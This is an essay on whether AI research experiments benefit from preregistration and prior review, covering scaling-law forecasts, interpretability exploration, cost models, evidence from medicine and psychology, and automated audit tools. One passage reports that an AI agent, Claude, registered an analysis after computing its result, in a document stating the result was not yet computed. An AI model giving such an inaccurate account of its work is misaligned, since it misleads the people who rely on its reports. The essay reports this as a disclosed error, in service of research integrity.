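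Much of the loss is a floor that more compute can't lower, so small percentage differences in loss matter. In the invented example, a run whose loss finishes 0.2% above its forecast only matches the forecast for a run with 7% less compute. A run that finishes 1% above its forecast matches the forecast for one with 30% less.

Marin later registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of which are used for each token. Marin's co-founder, Liang (2026), gives this figure in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Hall reports that the run finished within 1% of the prediction, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.27.

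Marin published a prediction of its 535-billion-parameter model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, calls the prediction a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. The run finished on 5 November 2026, after changes to the data mixture and the length of the training texts. A worse score than predicted would count against the forecast, but a better one would be little evidence of the scaling law's accuracy, since the changes could explain the difference.

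An approver can use a forecast to decide whether the expected model is worth its cost, and the team can spot faults during the run by comparing the forecast with the actual loss. Dial thinks a registered forecast is meaningful only if the team has worked on making it accurate and chosen an architecture it trusts to scale predictably. A lab that rewarded only forecast accuracy might avoid an unfamiliar design that would have produced a better model.

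Small runs can also help a team choose what to forecast. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes just over 1,000 small training runs with different mixtures of topics and text quality. Marin fitted a formula that estimates benchmark performance from the mixture, and used it to choose the data for its large run. At $300 per review, reviewing these runs separately would have cost more than $300,000, so one approval for the whole set makes more sense. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also describes a process for basing design decisions about a large model on scaling.

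### How far to trust the forecast

Forecasts can also be accurate outside language modelling. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data at 136 combinations of model size and compute. It then predicted the losses of five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times the most compute used in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

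But the uncertainty grows with the distance from the small runs. In the invented example, an error of 0.01 in α changes the predicted gap above the floor by about 2% for a run ten times larger and by about 6% for one 300 times larger. Uncertainty about the floor adds to this. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* also warns that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve. For example, Dial notes that the losses of Marin's two earlier large runs are not directly comparable because one used more code, which lowers the loss.

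Standard statistical intervals can badly understate the uncertainty in a forecast. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated scaling data and forecast beyond the fitted range. Intervals that should have contained the outcomes 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time. This figure is joint coverage, which normally requires every interval in a set to contain its outcome, so single intervals may have done better. Still, a team that stopped runs whenever the loss fell outside such an interval could stop many healthy ones.

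Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose testing a fitted law on runs kept out of the fit and using the errors to set the width of its prediction interval. Their target was 90% coverage, and the actual coverage was 89.7%. However, the data were artificial, and methods of this kind usually rely on the new case resembling the cases used to set the width, which may not hold for a run 300 times larger.

The registration has to name the scaling law as well as the predicted number, because a researcher who chose among laws after seeing the large run could make almost any forecast look good. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several scaling laws only to cheaper runs, then compared their predictions on 112 expensive ones. The best general law had an average error of 0.60%. The Chinchilla law, which adds separate terms for model size and amount of data, had an error 3.9 times as large.

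A good forecast of loss also doesn't directly predict what a model can do. According to Marin's page for the Delphi model, benchmark scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even while the model's probabilities for the answers improve smoothly. If the probability of the right answer rises from 5% to 20% but a wrong answer still has 40%, a model that gives its most likely answer still gets the question wrong. Marin therefore predicts the probabilities first, then converts them into scores with a curve fitted to other models.

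### Why interpretability rarely has such a law

Scaling laws depend on a quantity that changes smoothly as models grow and that researchers can measure the same way at every size. Few interpretability questions involve such a quantity. The researcher in the earlier example wants to know whether a 32-layer model relies on a truth direction in layer 20. A six-layer model has no layer 20, may represent truth differently, and may be unable to judge the statements. Even if she found truth directions in five small models, she would have no tested formula for predicting how much accuracy the large model would lose when she removed its truth direction.

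The measurements can also depend on choices that have no natural equivalent across model sizes. For example, Shi and colleagues' trend for the LLaMA-1 models reversed when they corrected for the choice of layers. Approvers usually can't predict the result of a large interpretability run from a pilot, so they have to rely more on the quality of the design.

### The case for exploring first

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers, divides research into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses about it, and turning the findings into clear claims to communicate. During exploration, the goal is simply to gain information. Nanda thinks beginners often get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and a clear next step, when they don't yet know which questions to ask. Often most of the work is discovering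 the right question, such as where in a model some information is stored, and turning it into a precise hypothesis can then be easy.

Nanda also warns that ordinary hypothesis testing can mislead at this stage because it seems to assume the researcher can list all the hypotheses. He thinks most of the probability should normally go to "something I haven't thought of yet".

A small calculation supports the point. Suppose a researcher gives explanations A and B a probability of 20% each, and leaves 60% for explanations that she hasn't thought of. She designs a test whose predicted result has a 90% chance of occurring if A is true and a 10% chance if B is true. If neither is true, the chance is 50%. When the result occurs, the probability of A becomes

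(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.36.

The probability of explanation B falls to 4%, so the test has separated the two explanations very well. But the probability that neither is right is still 60%. A reviewer could approve this experiment as a clean test even though the researcher might have learned more by looking at the model in ten different ways.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how quickly the experiment can be run. Nanda values interpretability partly because researchers can get from an idea to a result very quickly, and he advises them to learn as much as they can per unit of time. He doesn't mind if they believe something false for a while, as long as they keep trying to disprove it. If an experiment takes ten minutes and its review takes a day, a researcher tries one idea in a day when they could have tried 40.

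This is a strong argument against gating early work, but it doesn't justify weak evidence later. When researchers test hypotheses, Nanda wants them to measure effects, choose any case studies at random and look for boring alternative explanations. He estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. His estimate is a personal judgement, but it suggests that the problem registration addresses is common.

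### Experiments that cost a dollar

Horton and co-authors (2023), whom Vaccaro quotes, argue that registration suits traditional experiments, where high costs discourage researchers from trying many versions. But when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be."

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary. With a 5% false-positive rate, a researcher who tests a nonexistent effect in independent experiments needs an average of 20 tries to get a false positive. At Horton and co-authors' price, this costs $20 and takes ten minutes. Vaccaro points to reviews of published studies, where the data already exist and reanalysis costs almost nothing. Registering these reviews in registries such as PROSPERO is now widely endorsed, because reviewers can choose which studies and outcomes to include. Researchers in that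 field take the problem seriously, but their endorsement doesn't show that registration solves it.

The original researcher already knows which versions of an experiment she tried, so she can record them far more easily than a reviewer can rerun every possible version. Defenders of the objection could answer that cheap experiments are also cheap to check. Anyone could run all 2,430 versions of Vaccaro's anchoring experiment for $2,430 in about 20 hours, at a dollar and 30 seconds each. Vaccaro doubts that reviewers with deadlines would do this.

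For a very cheap experiment, running every reasonable version may be better than registering one. The researcher still has to plan beforehand which versions to include and how to combine them, so the objection is much stronger against review gates than against registration. In the cost model, each review of a one-dollar experiment loses about $600, while a short dated plan may take only a few minutes to write.

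### Do the replies meet the objections?

Another worry is that compulsory registration would prevent accidental discoveries. Vaccaro answers that researchers can explore freely if they label the work as exploratory. A surprising result they label honestly and then confirm in a registered study is more credible than one they pretend to have predicted. Vaccaro admits that registration takes more planning and may force researchers to report an analysis they later realise was not the best one.

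Labeling a result "exploratory" helps readers only if they also know how many attempts were made. A pattern found in one of five attempts deserves more attention than one found in one of 500, but both may carry the same label. Exploratory work therefore needs a complete log of attempts as much as a registered study does, and software can keep one without slowing anyone down.

Labels don't limit spending, so a lab could also give each researcher a capped budget to use without review. The cap has to apply to total spending, or a researcher could split a large run into many small ones. The break-even point is a rough guide to the size of the cap, but a dollar cap does little to limit false findings. With $1,580, a researcher could run 1,580 one-dollar tests, and if none of the effects existed, about 79 would still come out positive at the usual 5% error rate. Such findings should stay exploratory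 until they pass a test on new data.

A cap can also block useful exploration, because some problems appear only in long or large runs. While preparing its 535-billion-parameter model, Marin found that leaving out a penalty on the model's raw output scores made the loss blow up, but only when a model was trained on far more data than usual for its size. A researcher looking for unknown faults like this can't write a decision rule for them, but she can tell an approver what she will measure, why a smaller run would not be enough and when she will stop. Requiring a hypothesis for every expensive run would encourage researchers to invent one.

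The remaining proposal is to require review only for confirmatory or costly runs. The cost model supports review for costly runs, but review is harder to justify for cheap confirmatory tests. The truth-direction test, for example, helps decide whether to run a larger study that would use 400 GPU-hours, or $1,000 of compute at the assumed price. If one in five bad tests would wrongly lead to the larger study, stopping them saves an average of $70 per proposal in later compute, well below the $300 cost of review. For a test like this, registration alone is probably enough unless the reviewer is likely to improve the design or other people will rely on the result.

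Researchers could also avoid review by calling a test exploratory and presenting it as confirmatory once it succeeds. A lab can prevent this by checking that the plan predates the test. It also has to require new data, because a researcher who has spent weeks exploring one set of prompts may already know what results they will produce.

It is harder to set a rule for when to register a hypothesis. Nanda expects researchers to return to exploration when a hypothesis turns out to be badly posed or an experiment makes no sense. If each registration takes half a day and the hypothesis changes four times, the researcher spends two days on plans. Two days is little compared with a run that takes weeks, but a lot for an experiment that takes ten minutes. Researchers should therefore usually wait to register a hypothesis until it has survived a few quick attempts to disprove it, and disclose those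 attempts in the plan.

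## Evidence that registration and prior review improve research

Most of the quantitative evidence on registration and prior review comes from medicine, psychology and biology. There appears to be no study comparing AI researchers who register their experiments, or submit them for review, with similar researchers who do neither.

Advocates often fail to distinguish three claims about registered studies: that these studies report fewer positive results, describe their methods better, and produce findings that are more often true. Evidence for one claim may be of little use in judging the others.

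### Why fewer positive results can mislead

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 300 are true. Their tests detect 80% of the true ones, and flexible analysis produces false positives for 20% of the false ones. The table compares this starting point with two possible changes. In one, registration cuts the false-positive rate to 5%. In the other, researchers switch to smaller samples and detect only 45% of the true hypotheses.

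| | True hypotheses that pass | False hypotheses that pass | All positive results | Share of positive results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 240 | 140 | 380 | 63% |
| Less flexible analysis | 240 | 35 | 275 | 87% |
| Smaller samples | 135 | 140 | 275 | 49% |

Positive results fall from 380 to 275 in both cases, but the findings become more reliable in one and less reliable in the other. Counting positive results is therefore not enough to tell whether reliability improved.

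### Heart trials, registered reports and matched studies

*Preregistration and Transparency* describes a study by Kaplan and Irvin (2015) of randomised trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before researchers had to register their main outcome on ClinicalTrials.gov, 17 (57%) had statistically significant results. Of the 25 published after 2000, only 2 (8%) did. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and we would expect to see one if researchers had previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the data. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from other changes in medicine between the two periods. For example, if standard treatment improved, new drugs would have had less benefit to add.

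Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary psychology articles from roughly the same period. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Pick, Takola and colleagues also give these figures in their review of the evidence, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*.

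Selective publication could produce this gap by itself. Suppose 100 ordinary studies yield 44 positive results, and journals publish all 44 but only two of the other 56. The share of positive results in print is then 44/46, or 96%, even if no researcher has manipulated an analysis. Registered reports would still help readers then, because readers would see the negative studies. Researchers may also have chosen the format for replications, or for hypotheses they doubted. And because the format combines a dated plan, review before the data exist and a promise of publication, the comparison can't be used to separate their effects.

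Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) studied registration without prior review by comparing 193 registered psychology studies with 193 matched unregistered ones. According to Pick and colleagues, the shares of positive results in the two groups differed by one percentage point. The typical effect size was 0.29 in the registered studies and 0.36 in the others, which was not clear evidence of a difference. The registered studies did have larger samples.

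If each study counts as one result, the 95% interval for the difference in the rate of positive results extends about 9 percentage points either way. This comparison was therefore too small to rule out a modest effect of registration, but a gap like the 52 points that Scheel and colleagues found would very likely have shown up.

Other comparisons did find differences, but they grouped plain registrations with registered reports, so they don't show what registration achieves without peer review. Pick and colleagues cite one in which 48% of results were significant in registered articles and 66% in standard ones, and another in which the median effect sizes were 0.16 and 0.36, respectively.

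Vaccaro tells AI researchers that early evidence suggests the reforms are working, because registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Of the three studies cited for this, one mixes registered reports with studies that were only preregistered, one covers only registered reports, and the third is the comparison of 193 pairs. Vaccaro's stronger argument for registering AI experiments is that their results change easily with the prompt or model. But the evidence from psychology supports reviewing plans and guaranteeing publication better than it supports registration alone.

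### Better reporting

*Preregistration Works*, a study of animal research, scored papers on how fully they reported ten essential items, such as sample size and randomisation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 22 papers from registered studies averaged 0.794, compared with 0.637 for 13 other papers by the same authors and 0.593 for 20 papers from the same journals. The registered studies also had a lower risk of bias, for example in how researchers assigned animals to groups.

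The study's design cannot support the claim in its title. Mody, Zahara and colleagues (2026) object in *PREreview of Preregistration Works* that careful teams may be more likely to register. Comparing papers by the same authors partly addresses this, but there are only 13 such papers, and they may still differ in topic, type of study or date. Journals may also differ in how strictly they enforce the reporting guidelines. Mody and colleagues conclude that the study found a correlation but provides no strong evidence that registration caused the higher scores.

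Researchers have also rated registered reports as more rigorous and of higher quality than standard articles, according to work that Pick and colleagues cite. In another study, surveyed researchers believed that registration greatly improves their hypotheses, designs and analysis plans, but makes projects slightly longer and a little more stressful. These are opinions about quality, and a well-described study can still reach a false conclusion.

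### Truer findings

A direct test would repeat registered and unregistered studies and compare how often their results replicate. Protzko and colleagues reported part of such a test in a 2023 paper, which the journal retracted in 2024, partly because it wrongly stated that its central analyses were preregistered. They had repeated studies that used preregistration, large samples and transparent methods, and 86% of the repeats found a significant effect in the predicted direction, according to Spiegeloog, the University of Amsterdam's psychology magazine. Even if the paper's analyses had been preregistered, it couldn't have shown how much registering the original studies contributed to that rate, because those studies combined several good practices.

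AI research has one test of registration in which the truth was known. In that experiment, by Thomas and colleagues, most false results from one language model disappeared on the next, and at least half did even when both models came from the same company. The experiment bears directly on whether findings are true, but the researcher who registers is hypothetical, and the protection comes from testing a model that did not exist when the plan was made. The study does not show how often real AI researchers produce false results, or how much registering a test on an existing model would help.

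### What review has caught in AI experiments

AI research has examples of prior review, but no comparisons of research done with and without it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), researchers planted flaws in models that make medical predictions, then tested whether a language model could find them. Before the first run, they reviewed their own plan, programs and prompts, and amended seven points.

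When a call to the testing tool failed, the error message revealed the layer of code that added the planted flaw. The language model could have found the flaw without examining any predictions, which would have ruined the experiment. The team also found that one flaw reversed the effect of a factor that had almost no effect to begin with, so they replaced that flaw. The conventional program they planned to use for comparison had found none of the planted subgroups in a trial on simulated data. They improved it because the language model might otherwise have looked good only because the comparison program was weak.

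Nobody ran the original version, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The researchers also reviewed their own work, and an outsider might have found more or less. Still, they made all seven changes before any replies existed, so the results could not have influenced the changes.

None of the studies described above measures money or compute saved. Pick and colleagues cite Purgar and colleagues (2024), whose work, mostly about medicine, suggests that wider registration would make research more cost-effective by reducing waste. This is some evidence about money, but it doesn't show what an AI lab would save. Lu's gate postponed an expensive run, but nobody knows whether the run would have been worthwhile.

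AI labs could test this more easily than psychologists can, because they can assign projects to agents at random. A lab could require half of the agents to register a plan and pass a review, then have other agents test every positive finding on new data. Suppose 60% of findings normally hold up, and the lab wants a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. It needs

n = 3.24² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 200 positive findings per group.

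FARS cost $1,120 per paper, so at that rate 400 papers would cost about $450,000. The total would be higher because some papers would have no positive finding and the repeats would also use compute. The trial could also record how much compute each group used.

### Vague plans, silent changes and late registration

Registration can't have much effect if researchers write vague plans or ignore them. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,992 test statistics, and Pick and colleagues report that registered studies avoided p-hacking only when they had a specific analysis plan, especially one that justified the sample size. This may partly explain why the comparison of 193 pairs found so little.

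*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from several fields in which deviations from plans were common and often undisclosed. It also cites evidence that many plans are too vague to check. Its sources include *Pre-Analysis Plans* (2021), in which Ofosu and Posner examined 195 early plans from economics and political science. In a study of animal research, Mody and colleagues found inconsistencies in 28.2% of the comparisons between plan and paper, often in secondary outcomes or the number of animals. Very few of the changes had been justified.

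Few people check whether a paper followed its registered plan. Cummins and colleagues cite a survey of medical journal reviewers in which only 34.3% had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. Some authors may not know that they deviated, since comparing a long plan with a finished paper is tedious.

Like IatroBench, *Frontier Lag* (2026) had large deviations from its registered plan. The study examines how academic papers describe AI capabilities. Its registered analysis of one hypothesis was supposed to account for authors' affiliations and the type of publication, but the final data set contained neither. A reviewer could have caught this early by asking for a trial run of the analysis on a few papers.

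The plan for *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of how researchers check benchmarks, limited the damage when the authors dropped a planned human check of whether their metric measured what its name implied. The plan already contained a fallback, so they renamed the metric and withdrew the claims that had depended on the check. After discovering two unexpected problems, they also labelled every later analysis as exploratory.

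Other plans are saved too late for an outsider to review the saved version before the run begins. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) lists when the authors saved each plan in a private repository and when the first run began. At least four experiments started in the same minute as their plans were saved. These plans still count as registrations, and the authors may have spent days on them before saving them.

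Registering an analysis after seeing its result defeats the purpose of registration. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes studies that an AI agent, Claude, designed, ran and wrote up under a human author's direction. One analysis was registered a day after the agent had computed the result, in a document that said the result had not yet been computed. The author withdrew the document and disclosed the error. The project's history contained both dates, but a reader who saw only the document would have had no reason to doubt it.

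### Disclosure, logs and automated audits

Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie on the registration form, but expects lying to be riskier when the form's disclosures are combined with shared code and raw outputs. Logs kept by the company that runs the model would be harder to falsify than the researcher's own, although they would not include runs on another account or a downloaded model.

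Cummins and colleagues built RegCheck, a tool for checking papers against plans. The user provides both documents and chooses what to compare, such as the hypotheses or the sample size. The software splits the documents into passages and finds those most relevant to each item. A language model then judges whether the plan and the paper agree, and the user sees the exact passages behind each judgement.

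Pasting both documents into a chatbot would be quicker but less reliable. The answer can change with the wording of the request, and a model that has just reported a difference in the hypotheses may be more likely to report one in the analyses too. Unpublished papers could also end up in the chatbot company's training data. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating RegCheck, so its accuracy is not yet established. In economics, *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) examines how useful AI is for checking whether researchers kept to their plans.

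Results from related kinds of checking are encouraging. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how many known errors AI models could find in a set of policy evaluation papers. One model found 99% in July 2026, up from about 30% for the best models eighteen months earlier. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an AI agent to compare machine learning papers with their code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Machine learning researchers checked 120 of its findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial.

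Neither study tested whether AI can compare a paper with its registration, but the task is similar to what they tested. An accurate audit would make it much harder for researchers to deviate from a registration undetected. It would not find attempts that left no record, and it could pass a faithful report of a bad experiment. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* had all of its reports reviewed by a model from another company, and warns that the errors most likely to remain are those that look right to a language model.

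Audits are easier if the analysis is readable from the start. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes software for coding agents that study the behaviour of other AI systems. The agent writes its analysis in a standard form, and a web page displays each step so that people can check it without searching through hundreds of lines of logs. A lab could require a person to approve the steps on such a page before they run.

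### Conway's criticism

The psychologist Luke Conway thinks that advocates of registration have claimed far more than their evidence supports. *I’ve Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration* (Conway, October 2026) responds to the papers and arguments that advocates sent him after an earlier critical essay.

He argues that preregistration has not passed its own "manipulation check", the step that confirms a treatment changed what it was supposed to change. Registration is supposed to reduce flexible analysis, so registered studies should show less of it, but the comparison of 193 pairs, which Conway cited in his first essay, found no clear sign that they do. He also says that advocates measure the wrong things and seem uninterested in the right tests. The evidence above largely supports him, since most studies count positive results or score reporting, and hardly any test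 whether the findings are true.

Conway also objects to how people use registration, and criticises a colleague for dismissing hundreds of studies of cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) in favour of one failed registered replication. The evidence doesn't justify automatically giving a registered study that much weight. Merin's registered test passed with a metric that later failed on a known case, and a reader who looked only at the registration would have missed this.

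He is less convincing when he calls the concern about replication largely a manufactured panic. In the 2015 replication project, most repeats of psychology studies found no significant result. In a more recent project, researchers retested 274 claims from several disciplines and found a significant result in the original direction for 55%, with typical effects less than half the original size. The problem is real, but these results don't show that registration would solve it.

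Conway concedes that preregistration can serve a "small-but-important function". His criticism therefore counts against making registration a condition for believing a study, but much less against asking AI researchers for a short dated plan.

### Practical objections from AI and biology

In a column for the online magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Gundersen considered the case against registered reports in AI. Registered reports don't suit theoretical or exploratory work. Review delays the experiment, so someone else may publish a researcher's new idea first. Most AI conferences have a single deadline, which leaves no time for a second review. If a conference did accept plans in advance, some authors might not finish, leaving it with descriptions of experiments but no results. The NeurIPS workshops got around the single deadline, but they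 seem to have run into this last problem.

Gundersen also considered whether AI might not need registered reports because the field is mainly theoretical or because its experiments are already reliably rigorous, and he rejected both reasons. An earlier survey he worked on had found that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental, and other researchers had failed to reproduce many published improvements. He concluded that he could not build a case against registered reports and that journals should offer them. None of the 20 leading AI journals he checked offered them, although 18 encouraged authors to share code and data.

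The column is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why the format is rare in AI than as an argument against it. Delay remains a serious objection in a field where a new model can make a question obsolete within months. Internal review at a lab avoids most of the delay, since a colleague can review a plan in an afternoon. But it doesn't come with a promise of publication, and that promise may be part of why registered reports contain so many negative results.

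Experimental biologists have also been slow to adopt registration. In *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?*, Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues (2026) accept that registration can make published research more credible, but ask what prevents its adoption and whether the format could suit researchers better. Two of them, Neves and Amaral, had earlier suggested a lighter measure in *Addressing selective reporting of experiments through predefined exclusion criteria*, which is to decide beforehand what would justify leaving an experiment out. Biologists often leave out experiments that "did not work" to give a paper a clear story.

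This would suit AI experiments that use little compute. A team could write one rule for a whole project, under which a run is invalid only if it crashes, its positive control fails or its baseline misses a known score, and then report every valid run. This would stop researchers from dismissing an unwelcome result as a failed run, though they could still choose their metric after seeing the results.

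### A registry for AI safety experiments

The AI safety researcher Aaron Scher has considered a registry for the field's experiments. Researchers would submit their plans before starting, and a linked journal would guarantee to publish their results, including negative ones. Scher hoped this would save time and compute by stopping researchers from unknowingly repeating one another's failures. AI systems might also be able to forecast how new models will behave using thousands of small negative results, more than a person could read.

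Scher lists many drawbacks. A failed experiment is informative only if the people who ran it were competent, so someone would have to review the submissions, and the best reviewers may have better uses for their time. Some safety work is private and would never appear. Researchers might not want to write up negative results for a journal that their colleagues don't respect. They might copy one another's ideas more, although a registry could also stop them from all trying the same bad idea first.

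Listing a dangerous experiment in a registry could draw attention to it, but omitting it could leave an obvious gap that helps outsiders infer where to look. Scher doubts this second worry, since it would count against any clear overview of the field. Registering an experiment also shouldn't oblige researchers to publish a dangerous result, but if they publish nothing, their silence may reveal that they found something.

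Scher concluded that the registry was probably not a good idea, given its costs and its low chance of success. He suggested that respected researchers could publicly encourage negative results, and that funders could offer small grants for writing them up. Both would be much cheaper than a registry, and AI agents have since made failed experiments easier to write up. But neither would reveal how many experiments researchers had started and then abandoned without reporting, which a registry would show even if nobody reviewed the plans.
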